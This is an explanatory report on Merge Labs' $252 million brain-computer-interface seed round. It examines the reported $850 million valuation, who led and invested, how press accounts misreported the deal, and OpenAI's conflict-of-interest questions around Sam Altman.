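# The seed financing of Merge Labs: size, valuation and investors

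## Merge Labs and how to read a seed round

Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up, announced a $252 million seed round on 15 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The company did not disclose its valuation, which press reports going back to August 2025 put at $850 million. The named investors are OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video-game company Valve.

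A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, or sends signals to it, so that a person can interact with a machine. The best-known company in the field is Elon Musk's Neuralink, which implants chips that let paralysed people control laptops and robot arms. Merge plans to start with medical products too, and later to sell to the general public. OpenAI invested in Merge, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded.

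### The company

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman are researchers, while Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman are technology entrepreneurs. Altman takes part "in a personal capacity", not on behalf of OpenAI. Shapiro is a professor of chemical and medical engineering at Caltech. Blania runs World, an identity-verification project that Altman has backed heavily, and Herbig knows both men through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World.

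Norman and Aflalo came from Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit they had co-founded to build ultrasound-based BCIs. In a Business Wire release, Forest described itself as a focused research organisation, a kind of nonprofit start-up set up to produce scientific tools and datasets. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), Merge began a few years ago as an internal project at Forest. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* gives the founders' own version. Norman, while at Forest, started to think about a company that could take the technology further. Meanwhile, Blania, Altman and Herbig were interviewing BCI scientists, and they decided that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. Core Memory's writer, Ashlee Vance, put Altman and Norman in touch around September 2024. The two accounts are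 compatible, but Core Memory's is closer to the events, since Vance met every founder except Altman (and had a small part in the story himself). WIRED published an article about the company in December 2025, before its launch, according to *Neurotech Notables #46* (2026), a newsletter on the field.

Merge aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound and, in the words of a company blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE, to "avoid implants into brain tissue". An electrode picks up only the neurons close to it, and the most aggressive current implants go a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can travel through almost the whole brain, a distance of many centimetres, and Norman told Core Memory that it still resolves detail of about a tenth of a millimetre. To get a better signal, Merge wants to give neurons proteins that respond to neural activity in a way ultrasound can detect. The founders have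 not explained how they would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes they would use a gene therapy, and notes that no current one could spread widely enough through the brain. An early device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, which would still mean getting through the skull. A fully external device might follow one day. Blania expects the work to take many years. The approach seems not to have changed by October 2026, when *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) described Merge as building an interface powered by ultrasound.

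At launch, Merge had fewer than 50 employees and no president or chief executive, according to Swetlitz's *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*. This is an Australian reprint of the full Bloomberg story, with the sum in the headline converted to Australian dollars. Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell* (2026) adds that Merge is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

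### What the terms mean

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The company issues new shares for the sale, so existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of a company that now has more cash. Later rounds are usually called Series A, Series B and so on.

A seed round can be any size, because the term refers only to the stage of funding, but most are far smaller than this one. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which tracks 31 companies, lists seed rounds of $8 million for Axoft in 2022, $10 million for Coherence Neuro in 2025 and $28 million for Paradromics in 2021. Merge raised about nine times as much as Paradromics. Another Forest co-founder, Will Biederman, started Bridge Neurotech in 2026 to build its own ultrasound BCI, and Constantin reported that the company came out of stealth with $13.5 million.

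Swetlitz cites data from the research firm PitchBook showing that, among the major BCI companies, only Neuralink had raised more in a single round. That depends somewhat on which companies count as major, because *Neurotech Notables #46* lists a $280 million raise by China's BrainCo in the same month. The comparison is also out of date, since PL Neuro records a $400 million round for Science Corporation, another BCI company, in November 2026.

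The lead investor negotiates the price and terms of a round, and the others generally accept them. The largest investor puts in the most money. Often one firm is both, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Bain Capital led Merge's round and that OpenAI was the largest investor. Who set the price matters more than usual here because OpenAI has a close tie to a founder. Calling OpenAI the largest investor also leaves the size of its investment unclear, since the largest of ten investors might have supplied $30 million of the $252 million or $200 million of it.

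OpenAI has the right to appoint a board observer at Merge, who can attend board meetings but not vote. In January 2026 it had not yet chosen anyone. Altman is a full director in a personal capacity, and the spokesperson said he could stay on if he stopped being OpenAI's chief executive. Merge told Bloomberg that the rest of the board consisted of its "four other co-founders". That makes five people, but OpenAI lists six co-founders, so either one of the six has no seat or one of the counts is wrong.

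### What share $252 million buys

The pre-money valuation is the value put on a company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is the value after it. The difference between them is simply the cash that came in:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

So a valuation of $850 million leads to two different answers, depending on which kind it is.

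| If $850 million is | Value before | New money | Value after | New investors hold | Earlier holders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| post-money | $598 million | $252 million | $850 million | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| pre-money | $850 million | $252 million | $1,102 million | 22.9% | 77.1% |

If the valuation was pre-money, the investors valued the existing company 42% higher than if it was post-money, and their stake was nearly seven percentage points smaller.

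None of the reports cited here specifies whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. SiliconANGLE, retelling the Financial Times story of August 2025, cites sources saying that Merge was "targeting a valuation of $850 million". Engadget's *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival* says the fundraising "will set its valuation at $850 million", which perhaps sounds more like post-money, but this paraphrases somebody else's reporting, so the wording is weak evidence. TechInformed, writing after the launch, says the financing valued Merge at "roughly $850 million".

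Such vagueness is common in deal reporting. An August newsletter from Axios (2026) listed one company in talks at $6 billion pre-money, a second (Starcloud, which develops orbital data centres) raising $250 million at $2.3 billion post-money, and a third (Fasset, a digital bank) raising $68 million at "a $1b valuation", without specifying pre- or post-money. The omission hardly matters for Fasset, because the new investors hold 6.8% if the valuation is post-money and 6.4% if it is pre-money. But the difference grows quickly as the new money gets larger relative to the valuation, and Merge raised a sum equal to 30% of its reported valuation.

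The calculation also assumes that all $252 million went into new shares at a single price. The percentages would change if, for example, some of the money came in as notes that convert into shares later. Using the $250 million figure from TechCrunch's source would change either percentage by less than a quarter of a point. The valuation is a much bigger uncertainty, because it was a target that people described five months before the announcement, and investors may have settled on another price by January. A post-money valuation of $1 billion would give them 25.2%.

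These percentages cover the new investors as a group. They don't show how the founders and staff divided the rest, including Altman's share.

### Which documents could confirm the terms

A private company in the United States can sell shares to a small group of investors without publishing the price. The people who know the terms are the founders, the investors, their lawyers and perhaps investors who declined the deal. Most will have agreed to keep the terms confidential, so those who talk to reporters do so anonymously. Some have a reason to talk, because a high valuation in the press can help attract other investors and new staff. A figure reported during negotiations reflects what the parties wanted at that point. Such reports have some value, but a later document needs to confirm the figure.

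The simplest such document is a statement from one of the parties. OpenAI published one on the day of the launch, without the size of the round or a valuation. Merge published its own post the same day, also without a valuation. The OpenAI spokesperson did disclose who led the round, who invested the most and who may attend board meetings.

A second possibility is a Form D, the notice that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when it sells shares privately under certain exemptions from registration. The SEC (2026) requires the form within 15 days after the first sale and publishes it in its EDGAR database. The deadline was 30 January 2026 if Merge's first sale took place on the day of the announcement, or earlier if investors had already committed by then.

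Companies report the amount sold on Form D and name their officers and directors. The biotechnology company Life Biosciences reported $31,000,002 and eight executives and directors in its April 2026 filing, according to Innolope's *Life Biosciences LLC*. Some of the older entries in PL Neuro's index also come from Form D filings, including $39,312,497 for Neuralink in 2019. A Form D from Merge would settle the size of the round and probably the number of directors, but not the $850 million valuation, because the form has no field for a valuation or a price per share.

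The company's name complicates the search for a filing. An unrelated Merge Labs, a virtual-reality business in San Antonio, reported raising $10,112,801 from 47 investors in a regulatory filing reproduced in Xconomy's *Merge Labs Lands $10,112,801 New Financing Round* (2016). Anyone searching for the name may find that company first. Altman's company may also file under another name. According to trademarkregistration.app's *MERGE LABS*, a Delaware-based company called Labs for Humanity, Inc. applied for the trademark on 17 November 2025, for goods that include BCI devices and gene therapy products for BCI systems. Those goods fit Merge's plans closely enough that Labs for Humanity is probably its legal name or an affiliate.

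Web searches under both names turned up no Form D for the 2026 round. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not include EDGAR itself and general search engines cover it incompletely. Merge may also not have had to file one. Form D covers sales under Rules 504, 506(b) and 506(c) of Regulation D and section 4(a)(5) of the Securities Act, according to the SEC's *Form D Data Sets*. Some start-ups instead rely on section 4(a)(2) of the Act, which does not require the form, partly to keep a round quiet. PL Neuro's entry for Merge, which it reviewed on 25 November 2026, has a single record, the $252 million, with its basis labelled "Reported source". Neuralink and Science Corporation have the label "Primary source".

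That leaves the investors' own filings. Newell is a private individual and Bain Capital a private firm, and neither has a general duty to publish what it paid. OpenAI may come to have one, because it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 by June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. An S-1 is the registration document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. It must describe the company's significant related-party transactions, meaning deals with people or firms that have close ties to it, such as its executives. Only the SEC sees a confidential draft at first, but the company must publish the filing before it markets the shares. If OpenAI gave both the price of its stake in Merge and the percentage it received, readers could work out the valuation. For example, a hypothetical $100 million would have bought 11.8% of Merge if the $850 million was post-money, and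 9.1% if it was pre-money.

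## The round as reported in 2025 and as announced in January 2026

The Financial Times first reported the round on 12 August 2025. Citing three people familiar with the plans, it reported that Merge was raising money at an $850 million valuation and expected much of it to come from OpenAI's ventures team. Altman would co-found the company with Blania but would not run it day to day or invest his own money. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI to lead $250M investment in competitor to Elon Musk’s Neuralink* in Becker's Hospital Review.

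The Information, a technology news site, reported the same day that Merge was in early talks to raise $250 million, also at a valuation of $850 million. Investing.com summarised both stories in *OpenAI mulls investing in brain implant startup to rival Musk's Neuralink* (2025). TechCrunch's *Sam Altman, OpenAI will reportedly back a startup* (Bort, 2025) repeated the Financial Times's account. A person familiar with the deal also told TechCrunch that OpenAI had not yet committed to taking part and that the terms could change.

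In August 2025, Merge had a funding target but no deal, and the investor it was mainly counting on had not agreed to anything. The $850 million figure also had less independent support than the number of articles suggests. The Financial Times and The Information may have spoken to some of the same people, and The American Bazaar credits the figure to TechCrunch, which seems to have taken it from the Financial Times.

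### How retellings turned a plan into a deal

Most of the articles that followed repeated the numbers but left out some of the uncertainty. On 13 August, The Independent's *OpenAI eyes brain implant startup to take on Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2025) cited the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI was planning to lead a $250 million round. Becker's Hospital Review put the same claim in its headline. According to Investing.com's summary of the Financial Times story, OpenAI would provide most of the new capital, which would make it the largest investor but not necessarily the lead.

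A day later, TBPN Digest's news summary *OpenAI and Sam Altman back Merge Labs, a Neuralink rival* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Altman "invest $250 million" in Merge. This wording presented early talks as a completed deal and attributed the whole round to OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI had not committed, and Altman, according to the Financial Times, was not going to invest.

Several outlets mistakenly reported that Altman planned to invest. The American Bazaar opens by saying that he and OpenAI both planned to, though it later repeats TechCrunch's caution about the talks. The Independent makes the same claim about Altman in a photo caption, and Notebookcheck's *Sam Altman is planning on investing in Neuralink’s rival, reports say* describes him as talking with Merge about backing it, as if he were an outsider. The mistake may come from the word "back" in Bort's headline, which is applied to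 both Altman and OpenAI. It fairly describes a founder and a possible investor, but many readers would take it to mean that both were putting in money.

Some articles also misreported the valuation. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* says that Merge had "already reached" $850 million, when that valuation was still under discussion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI, Altman challenges Musk with a Neuralink rival* mistakes the valuation for the size of the round and describes Merge as raising $850 million, mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's share alone would then have been more than $425 million, well above the $250 million that Merge wanted from all investors combined.

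According to Sources' *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs*, the talks were still going on in late October, and Altman had recruited Shapiro, who had a prominent part in the discussions with investors. The August reports had named only Altman and Blania as founders. Neither is a neuroscientist, so Shapiro's arrival gave investors someone who could answer questions about the technology. The newsletter also said Merge expected to raise "hundreds of millions of dollars from OpenAI and others", but it credited this to the Financial Times, so it adds little evidence on the sum. It predicted an announcement within weeks, but the announcement came in mid-January.

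### The announcement

Bloomberg's story and Core Memory's interview with the founders, both published on 15 January 2026, gave the size of the round as $252 million. Neither attributed the figure to anyone, but both outlets had spoken to the company, so it most likely came from Merge.

TechCrunch's article, *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*, describes the seed round as undisclosed, but a source familiar with the matter confirmed earlier reports of a $250 million round at an $850 million valuation, in which OpenAI made the largest single investment. The $250 million total is compatible with the $252 million reported elsewhere if TechCrunch's source was rounding. The $252 million figure is the better one to cite because it is more precise and two outlets with access to the company used it.

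The valuation has weaker support, because neither Merge nor OpenAI disclosed it. TechInformed credits the $850 million figure to both Bloomberg and TechCrunch, but the Bloomberg story doesn't give it. TechCrunch's source is therefore the only person known to have given the figure after the round closed. This is better evidence than the August reports, because the investors had since agreed on a price. But the source is anonymous, was confirming a number that had been in the press for five months, and may not have checked it against the final documents.

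Merge told Bloomberg that it had no immediate plans to raise more. It probably didn't need to, since it had fewer than 50 employees and had raised more than $5 million for each. Core Memory put the staff at a couple of dozen, which would be roughly $10 million each. Shapiro explained that Merge had hard scientific and engineering problems to solve first, and could solve them faster as a well-funded research lab. Some of that work will be expensive. Core Memory estimates that making enough of a gene therapy for one adult's brain would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

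| | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The Information and Bort's source: early talks | Bloomberg and Core Memory: money raised |
| Size | The Information: $250 million sought | Bloomberg and Core Memory: $252 million; TechCrunch's source: $250 million |
| Valuation | Financial Times and The Information: $850 million | TechCrunch's source: $850 million; Merge: not disclosed |
| OpenAI's part | Financial Times: much of the money expected from it; Bort's source: not committed | OpenAI spokesperson and TechCrunch's source: largest investor |
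| Lead investor | The Independent, citing the Financial Times: OpenAI planned to lead | OpenAI spokesperson: Bain Capital |
| Altman's part | Financial Times: co-founder, no day-to-day role, no money of his own | OpenAI: co-founder in a personal capacity |

The round's size and valuation hardly changed. The main changes were that OpenAI committed to invest and Bain Capital was named as an investor. In August, the Financial Times's sources expected much of the money to come from OpenAI, while in January the spokesperson described it only as the largest investor. OpenAI's share may have shrunk as others joined, or it may have been a majority all along.

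OpenAI's post says only that it is "participating" in the round, and The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* correctly describes the size of OpenAI's investment as unknown. Within a day of the launch, however, Fintool's *OpenAI Bets $252M on Altman's Brain-Computer Startup, Challenging Musk's Neuralink* (2026), bylined "Fintool Agent", repeated the mistake of August. It describes the entire $252 million as OpenAI's investment, although Bain Capital and Newell also contributed.

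### Who led the round

The best evidence that Bain Capital led the round is the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg. Several outlets wrote that OpenAI led it, including Hypebeast in the headline *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* refers to a round "led by OpenAI alongside investors including Bain Capital".

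Other details fit the spokesperson's version. In its post, OpenAI used the word "participating", which investors usually use when someone else is leading. TechCrunch's source said that OpenAI wrote the largest check but did not say that it led. The outlets that named OpenAI as the lead may have assumed that the biggest investor must be the lead, or repeated the wording from August.

OpenAI had a motive to name Bain as the lead investor, because a price set by an outside firm would leave OpenAI less open to the complaint that it agreed a generous valuation for its own chief executive's company. But a false statement would have been risky, because Bain and Merge both knew who had led the round and either could have contradicted it. Neither appears to have done so. Bain Capital probably did lead the round, although the only source for the claim is a spokesperson for another investor.

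It is less clear which part of Bain Capital invested. The firm manages private equity, life sciences, venture capital and other funds, and its venture arm is called Bain Capital Ventures. Bloomberg and Core Memory name Bain Capital, while Sourcery names Bain Capital Ventures and describes OpenAI as "participating" alongside it. Sourcery may be more precise, since a venture arm would be the natural investor in a seed round and people often shorten its name to the parent's. But Sourcery's article draws heavily on Core Memory's and cites no source for adding "Ventures". A web search found no statement from Bain about Merge, so "Bain Capital" is the safer name until the firm publishes one.

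### Newell and the other backers

Gabe Newell is the only individual whom Bloomberg and Core Memory name as an investor. He co-founded Valve, which runs the Steam games store, and Sourcery connects his interest in Merge with Valve's research into virtual reality and new input devices. Newell also has his own brain technology company, Starfish Neuroscience, according to Swetlitz. Merge and Starfish might become competitors. Nobody has reported how much Newell invested in Merge.

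Both outlets also mention other investors without naming them. No primary source identifies these investors, and OpenAI's post does not mention Bain Capital or Newell. VCBacked, a database of start-ups, lists two more backers, Starship Ventures and Interface Fund. They may be genuine, but the same entry describes Merge Labs as a provider of "a single API" for connecting software applications. The database has evidently confused Merge Labs with a similarly named company, so its list of investors needs confirmation from another source.

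StartupIntros (2025), another database, contains a worse error. It lists a $2.5 billion venture round for Merge, led by OpenAI and announced on 14 August 2025, which never took place. The date is two days after the Financial Times story and the sum is exactly ten times the $250 million under discussion, so a person or program probably recorded the talks as a completed deal and misplaced the decimal point. The sum also does not fit the reported $850 million valuation. A post-money valuation would have to include the $2.5 billion, and if the $850 million was pre-money, the new investors would have ended up with about 75% of the company.

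StartupIntros correctly lists the $252 million seed round in a separate entry, but adds it to the entry with the misplaced decimal point. This gives Merge a total of $2.8 billion raised, about eleven times the real figure. Correcting the decimal point would still leave a total of $502 million, because the database counts the same money twice, once as a rumour and once as a deal.

### How the round compares with others

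When Bloomberg reported in January that only Neuralink had raised more in a single round, the figures in PL Neuro's index agreed. Neuralink had raised $650 million in June 2025 and $323 million in November 2023. Outside Neuralink, the largest earlier round in the index was $200 million for Synchron, which makes a BCI that doctors insert through a blood vessel, in November 2025. Merge beat that by $52 million with its first round, while Synchron was on its fourth. (The index covers implanted devices and close relatives of them, so it omits BrainCo.)

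Precision Neuroscience, which makes a thin electrode film for the surface of the brain, raised $250 million in September 2026, close to Merge's total. Science Corporation then exceeded Merge's total with a $400 million Series D on 17 November. By PL Neuro's count, Merge's seed round is now the fourth-largest single BCI financing, after two by Neuralink and one by Science.

Valuations are harder to compare because most come from the press. Becker's Hospital Review gives $9 billion for Neuralink's 2025 round. The Independent gives the same valuation but puts the round at $600 million, while PL Neuro, using a primary source, puts it at $650 million. *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) gives $3.5 billion for Science, a figure TechCrunch got from a person familiar with the deal. The evidence for Merge's valuation is of the same kind. Precision's valuation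 was reportedly just over $1 billion.

| Company | Date | Raised | Reported valuation | Raised as a share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | June 2025 | $650 million | $9 billion | 7% |
| Merge Labs | January 2026 | $252 million | $850 million | 30% |
| Precision Neuroscience | September 2026 | $250 million | just over $1 billion | just under 25% |
| Science Corporation | November 2026 | $400 million | $3.5 billion | 11% |

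If all four valuations are post-money, the last column is the share of each company that the new investors bought. If all four are pre-money, the shares are smaller, but Merge's is still the largest. The order of Merge and Precision could change only if one's valuation is pre-money and the other's is post-money. So Merge probably sold a larger share than Precision to raise about the same amount. Neuralink raised more than two and a half times as much as Merge by selling a share roughly a quarter the size.

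This is what one would expect given the stages the companies had reached. Neuralink already had implants in patients. Science's first product, a retinal implant called PRIMA that restores some ability to read, was on sale in Germany when the company raised its $400 million. Merge had a few dozen employees, and the main components of its approach did not yet exist in a form usable in patients. For a company at that stage, the $850 million valuation is more surprising than the investors' willingness to take a large stake. Merge had no product or clinical results to value, so investors were presumably paying for the founders and the size of the market if the technology works.

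Merge's rank in the field also depends on whether one counts single rounds or total funding. PL Neuro ranks it fifth by total funding, behind Neuralink, Science, Precision and Synchron. Science raised $630 million in two rounds during 2026 and says it has raised more than $900 million since 2021. Merge's $252 million is nearly twice the $127 million that PL Neuro's index lists for the sixth-ranked company, China's Neuracle Technology, which raised that amount in six financings.

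Merge seems to have kept to its plan not to raise again soon. PL Neuro's index lists no second round, and news searches up to early December 2026 found none.

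## OpenAI's investment in its chief executive's start-up, 2026

OpenAI invested an undisclosed sum in Merge and agreed to work with the company on research. In return it got a stake and the right to appoint a board observer. The joint research will cover "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools", according to OpenAI's post. A scientific foundation model is a large AI model, trained on scientific data such as protein sequences or brain recordings, that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Such models might help Merge design the proteins it wants to put into neurons, or interpret the signals that come back. The post gives no terms for the collaboration, such as whether Merge pays for it, who owns the results, or whether OpenAI may do the same work for Merge's competitors.

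OpenAI says it invested because BCIs will be a "natural, human-centered way" for anyone to interact with AI. It argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, according to Swetlitz. OpenAI also expects the interfaces to depend on AI, because software will have to work out a person's intentions from limited and noisy signals.

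This is a plausible reason for an AI company to invest. OpenAI had already bought io, the designer Jony Ive's start-up, to develop a device without a screen as another new way for people to use its software. But any benefit from Merge is a long way off. Merge plans to start with medical products, and it told Bloomberg that it was too early to say what people would do with a high-bandwidth connection to the brain.

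### Merge's board

Altman holds his seat on Merge's board personally, so if he stopped being OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI would have only its observer at Merge's board meetings.

Merge's count of five directors conflicts with OpenAI's list of six co-founders. TechCrunch's article, *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*, lists the same six, so Merge almost certainly has six founders. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the co-founders were the board members, which suggests six directors unless one founder has no seat.

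On either count, founders held every board seat in January 2026. Bain Capital had none, although lead investors often ask for one. Merge also had no independent director, so nobody on the board could judge its dealings with OpenAI without a founder's ties to Altman.

### The circularity objection

TechCrunch called the deal circular. If Merge succeeds, people could use its devices to control OpenAI's software, which could bring OpenAI more users, and the prospect of those users justifies the investment. The investment also raises the value of a company that OpenAI's chief executive helped to found.

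The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because companies often invest in products that might bring them customers, and people who bought a Merge device to use ChatGPT would be real customers. Circular deals are more worrying when the investor's money comes directly back as revenue, which makes its sales look stronger than they are. Neither OpenAI nor TechCrunch mentions any agreement by Merge to buy OpenAI's services.

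The conflict of interest is more serious, because a new investor wants a low share price while existing shareholders want a high one. If Altman held shares in Merge, he would gain from OpenAI paying more. A 10% stake, for example, would be worth $85 million on paper at a post-money valuation of $850 million. OpenAI's name could also attract other investors and staff, which would help existing shareholders even if the price was fair. Bain Capital's role as lead investor makes an inflated price less likely, but it doesn't remove this benefit.

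Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the plan in September 2025, four months before the announcement. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, co-president Robert Weissman based the objection on OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit with a legal duty to pursue a charitable mission controls the business. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, ran the business and was about to co-found the company that OpenAI would fund. Weissman wrote that Altman "likely has a profit stake" in Merge, though he acknowledged that the details were murky.

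Weissman also pointed to Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded and chaired, and which seemed likely to partner with Merge. Neither OpenAI's post nor Swetlitz's story mentions a partnership. But Merge co-founders Blania and Herbig said at the launch that they would keep their jobs at Tools for Humanity. OpenAI was therefore funding a company run partly by people who already worked with its chief executive at another company.

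According to TechCrunch, the OpenAI Startup Fund had already invested in several other companies connected to Altman, including Red Queen Bio, Rain AI and Harvey.

### Altman's shareholding

TechCrunch described Merge as a start-up that Altman "owns". An April 2026 Wall Street Journal article about Altman's outside investments contradicted this. According to Oninvest's summary of the article, *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, Altman's spokesman said that Altman sat on Merge's board but owned no shares. Another summary, Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), also reports that Altman has no equity in Merge, but does not attribute the claim.

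The spokesman's statement is better evidence than TechCrunch's wording. TechCrunch cited no source for Altman's ownership and may have assumed he held shares because most co-founders do. The spokesman speaks for an interested party, but he was in a position to know, and OpenAI's lawyers or a congressional committee could later have exposed a false answer. The Financial Times's report that Altman would not invest his own money is consistent with the statement but doesn't prove it, because founders usually get their shares for almost nothing.

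In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued as of 31 December 2025. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes the exhibit, and a separate Oninvest article names the companies. Merge is not among them, but OpenAI announced its investment in Merge two weeks after the valuation date, so whoever compiled the list may not have counted Merge as a company that had dealt with OpenAI.

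If Altman holds no shares, he made no direct profit when OpenAI invested, and this removes the main financial part of the objection. The gain went to the other founders and anyone else who held shares. Altman may even have had some money on the other side, since Swetlitz reports that he also invested in Neuralink. (Swetlitz doesn't mention whether he still holds that stake.)

The problem of divided loyalty remains, because Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and also a director of Merge, with a duty to act in Merge's interests. The two companies may have to negotiate over access to OpenAI's models, its researchers' time or a second investment, and OpenAI might one day want to buy Merge. In each case, a better deal for one company could be worse for the other.

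Altman also has reasons besides shares to want Merge to succeed. TechCrunch notes that he wrote about a "merge" of humans and machines in a 2017 blog post and called it humanity's best-case scenario. His reputation and his rivalry with Musk are also tied to the company. According to Oninvest's summary, the Journal presented Merge as one of several cases in which Altman tried to use OpenAI's resources to back competitors of Musk's businesses.

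Merge could still grant Altman stock or options later, after OpenAI's money had helped to raise their value. Neither summary of the Journal's article mentions options or any holdings in Merge by his relatives or family office. It is reasonable to ask about such holdings because the Journal found that Altman's husband had invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. That investment was not public when Altman proposed that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake. There is no evidence of a similar holding in Merge.

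OpenAI's post does not mention who approved the investment or whether Altman took part in the decision.

### The contrast with Helion

Most of the 2026 criticism of Altman's outside interests concerned Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he first invested in 2014. His stake was worth $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the court exhibit. GeekWire reported that he had also chaired Helion's board while spending much of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power.

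Altman proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a new Helion round. The round would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion, and could have added billions of dollars to the value of his stake. Altman recused himself from the formal decision after making the proposal, but some employees were uneasy about it. Staff who reviewed the plan also doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI declined to invest.

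| | Merge Labs | Helion |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's holding | None, according to his spokesman | $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Altman's board role | Director | Former chair; left the board in March 2026 |
| OpenAI's investment | Largest in the seed round | Declined to invest about $500 million |
| Other agreement with OpenAI | Research collaboration | Right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035 |
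| Altman's part in OpenAI's decision | Not mentioned in OpenAI's post | Proposed the investment, then recused himself |

OpenAI turned down Helion, in which Altman had a large financial stake, and invested in Merge, in which he reportedly had no shares. The doubts about Helion's technology could by themselves explain the refusal, so these decisions do not prove that OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to Business Today, Helion has cited the power agreement in talks with prospective investors, so OpenAI may have helped to raise the value of Altman's stake without buying any shares. Merge could use its research collaboration in the same way, though Altman would not profit directly.

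### Congress and the attorneys general

Concern about Altman's investments goes back to November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive. Some directors felt they knew too little about his start-up holdings to judge whether he stood to gain from OpenAI's deals. After his return, a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and adopted a stricter policy, but never published the details.

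On 8 May 2026, three weeks after the Journal's article, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman. Its chairman, the Republican James Comer, said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was artificially inflating the valuations of start-ups. He asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or similar officer and, by 22 May, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

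Comer discussed Helion at length but did not name Merge. Merge would have been the better example in one respect, because OpenAI actually invested in it. He may have chosen Helion because it was a much clearer case of possible personal gain. His request was still broad enough to cover Merge, because he asked for documents that would include any audit committee review of the investment. None of the coverage cited here reports what OpenAI gave Comer's committee or whether the inquiry reached a conclusion.

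A few days later, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC in a letter to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. The Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026) named six states. The final number was ten, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) and the West Virginia Attorney General's release, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The Journal had seen a copy of the letter, perhaps before the last four states signed.

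The attorneys general were worried about state pension funds because OpenAI would probably join the main stock indexes soon after listing, and funds that track those indexes would have to buy its shares. They also argued that Altman's finances were only loosely aligned with OpenAI's because he had no direct equity in it. If his spokesman is right, Altman has no direct equity in either Merge or OpenAI, so he has little financial reason either to favour Merge or to make sure that OpenAI gets a good deal.

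Both letters cited the Journal's reporting, so they are not independent evidence of a conflict. They also arrived during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency the year before. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in court on 11 May that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor was well placed to know, but as Wegmann and colleagues report it, his testimony was general and did not address Merge.

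### Whether OpenAI would have to disclose the deal

The main US rule on related-party transactions is Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which applies to public companies and companies about to go public. A company must describe any transaction over $120,000 in which it took part and a "related person" had a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their close relatives. An S-1 must cover the company's last three financial years, which for a listing in 2027 would include January 2026.

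Altman is a related person of OpenAI, and OpenAI's investment was almost certainly far above $120,000, so disclosure would depend on whether he had a material interest in the deal. Under the instructions to Item 404, a person does not have an indirect material interest merely by being a director of the other company, so a directorship without shares would not by itself require disclosure. The exception also covers a director who owns shares, as long as all of OpenAI's related persons together own less than 10% of the other company.

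The answer under Item 404 could change if Altman had another interest in Merge, such as an executive job or a promise of future shares. OpenAI would then have to decide whether that interest was material. US accounting rules define related parties separately, based partly on influence over a company's management, so the investment might appear in the notes to OpenAI's accounts even if Item 404 did not require disclosure. OpenAI could also choose to disclose the deal because Altman's investments have received so much attention.

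Item 404 also requires a company to describe its policies for reviewing and approving related-party transactions. OpenAI would therefore have to disclose at least part of the conflict policy it has kept private since Altman's return, even if the prospectus did not mention Merge.

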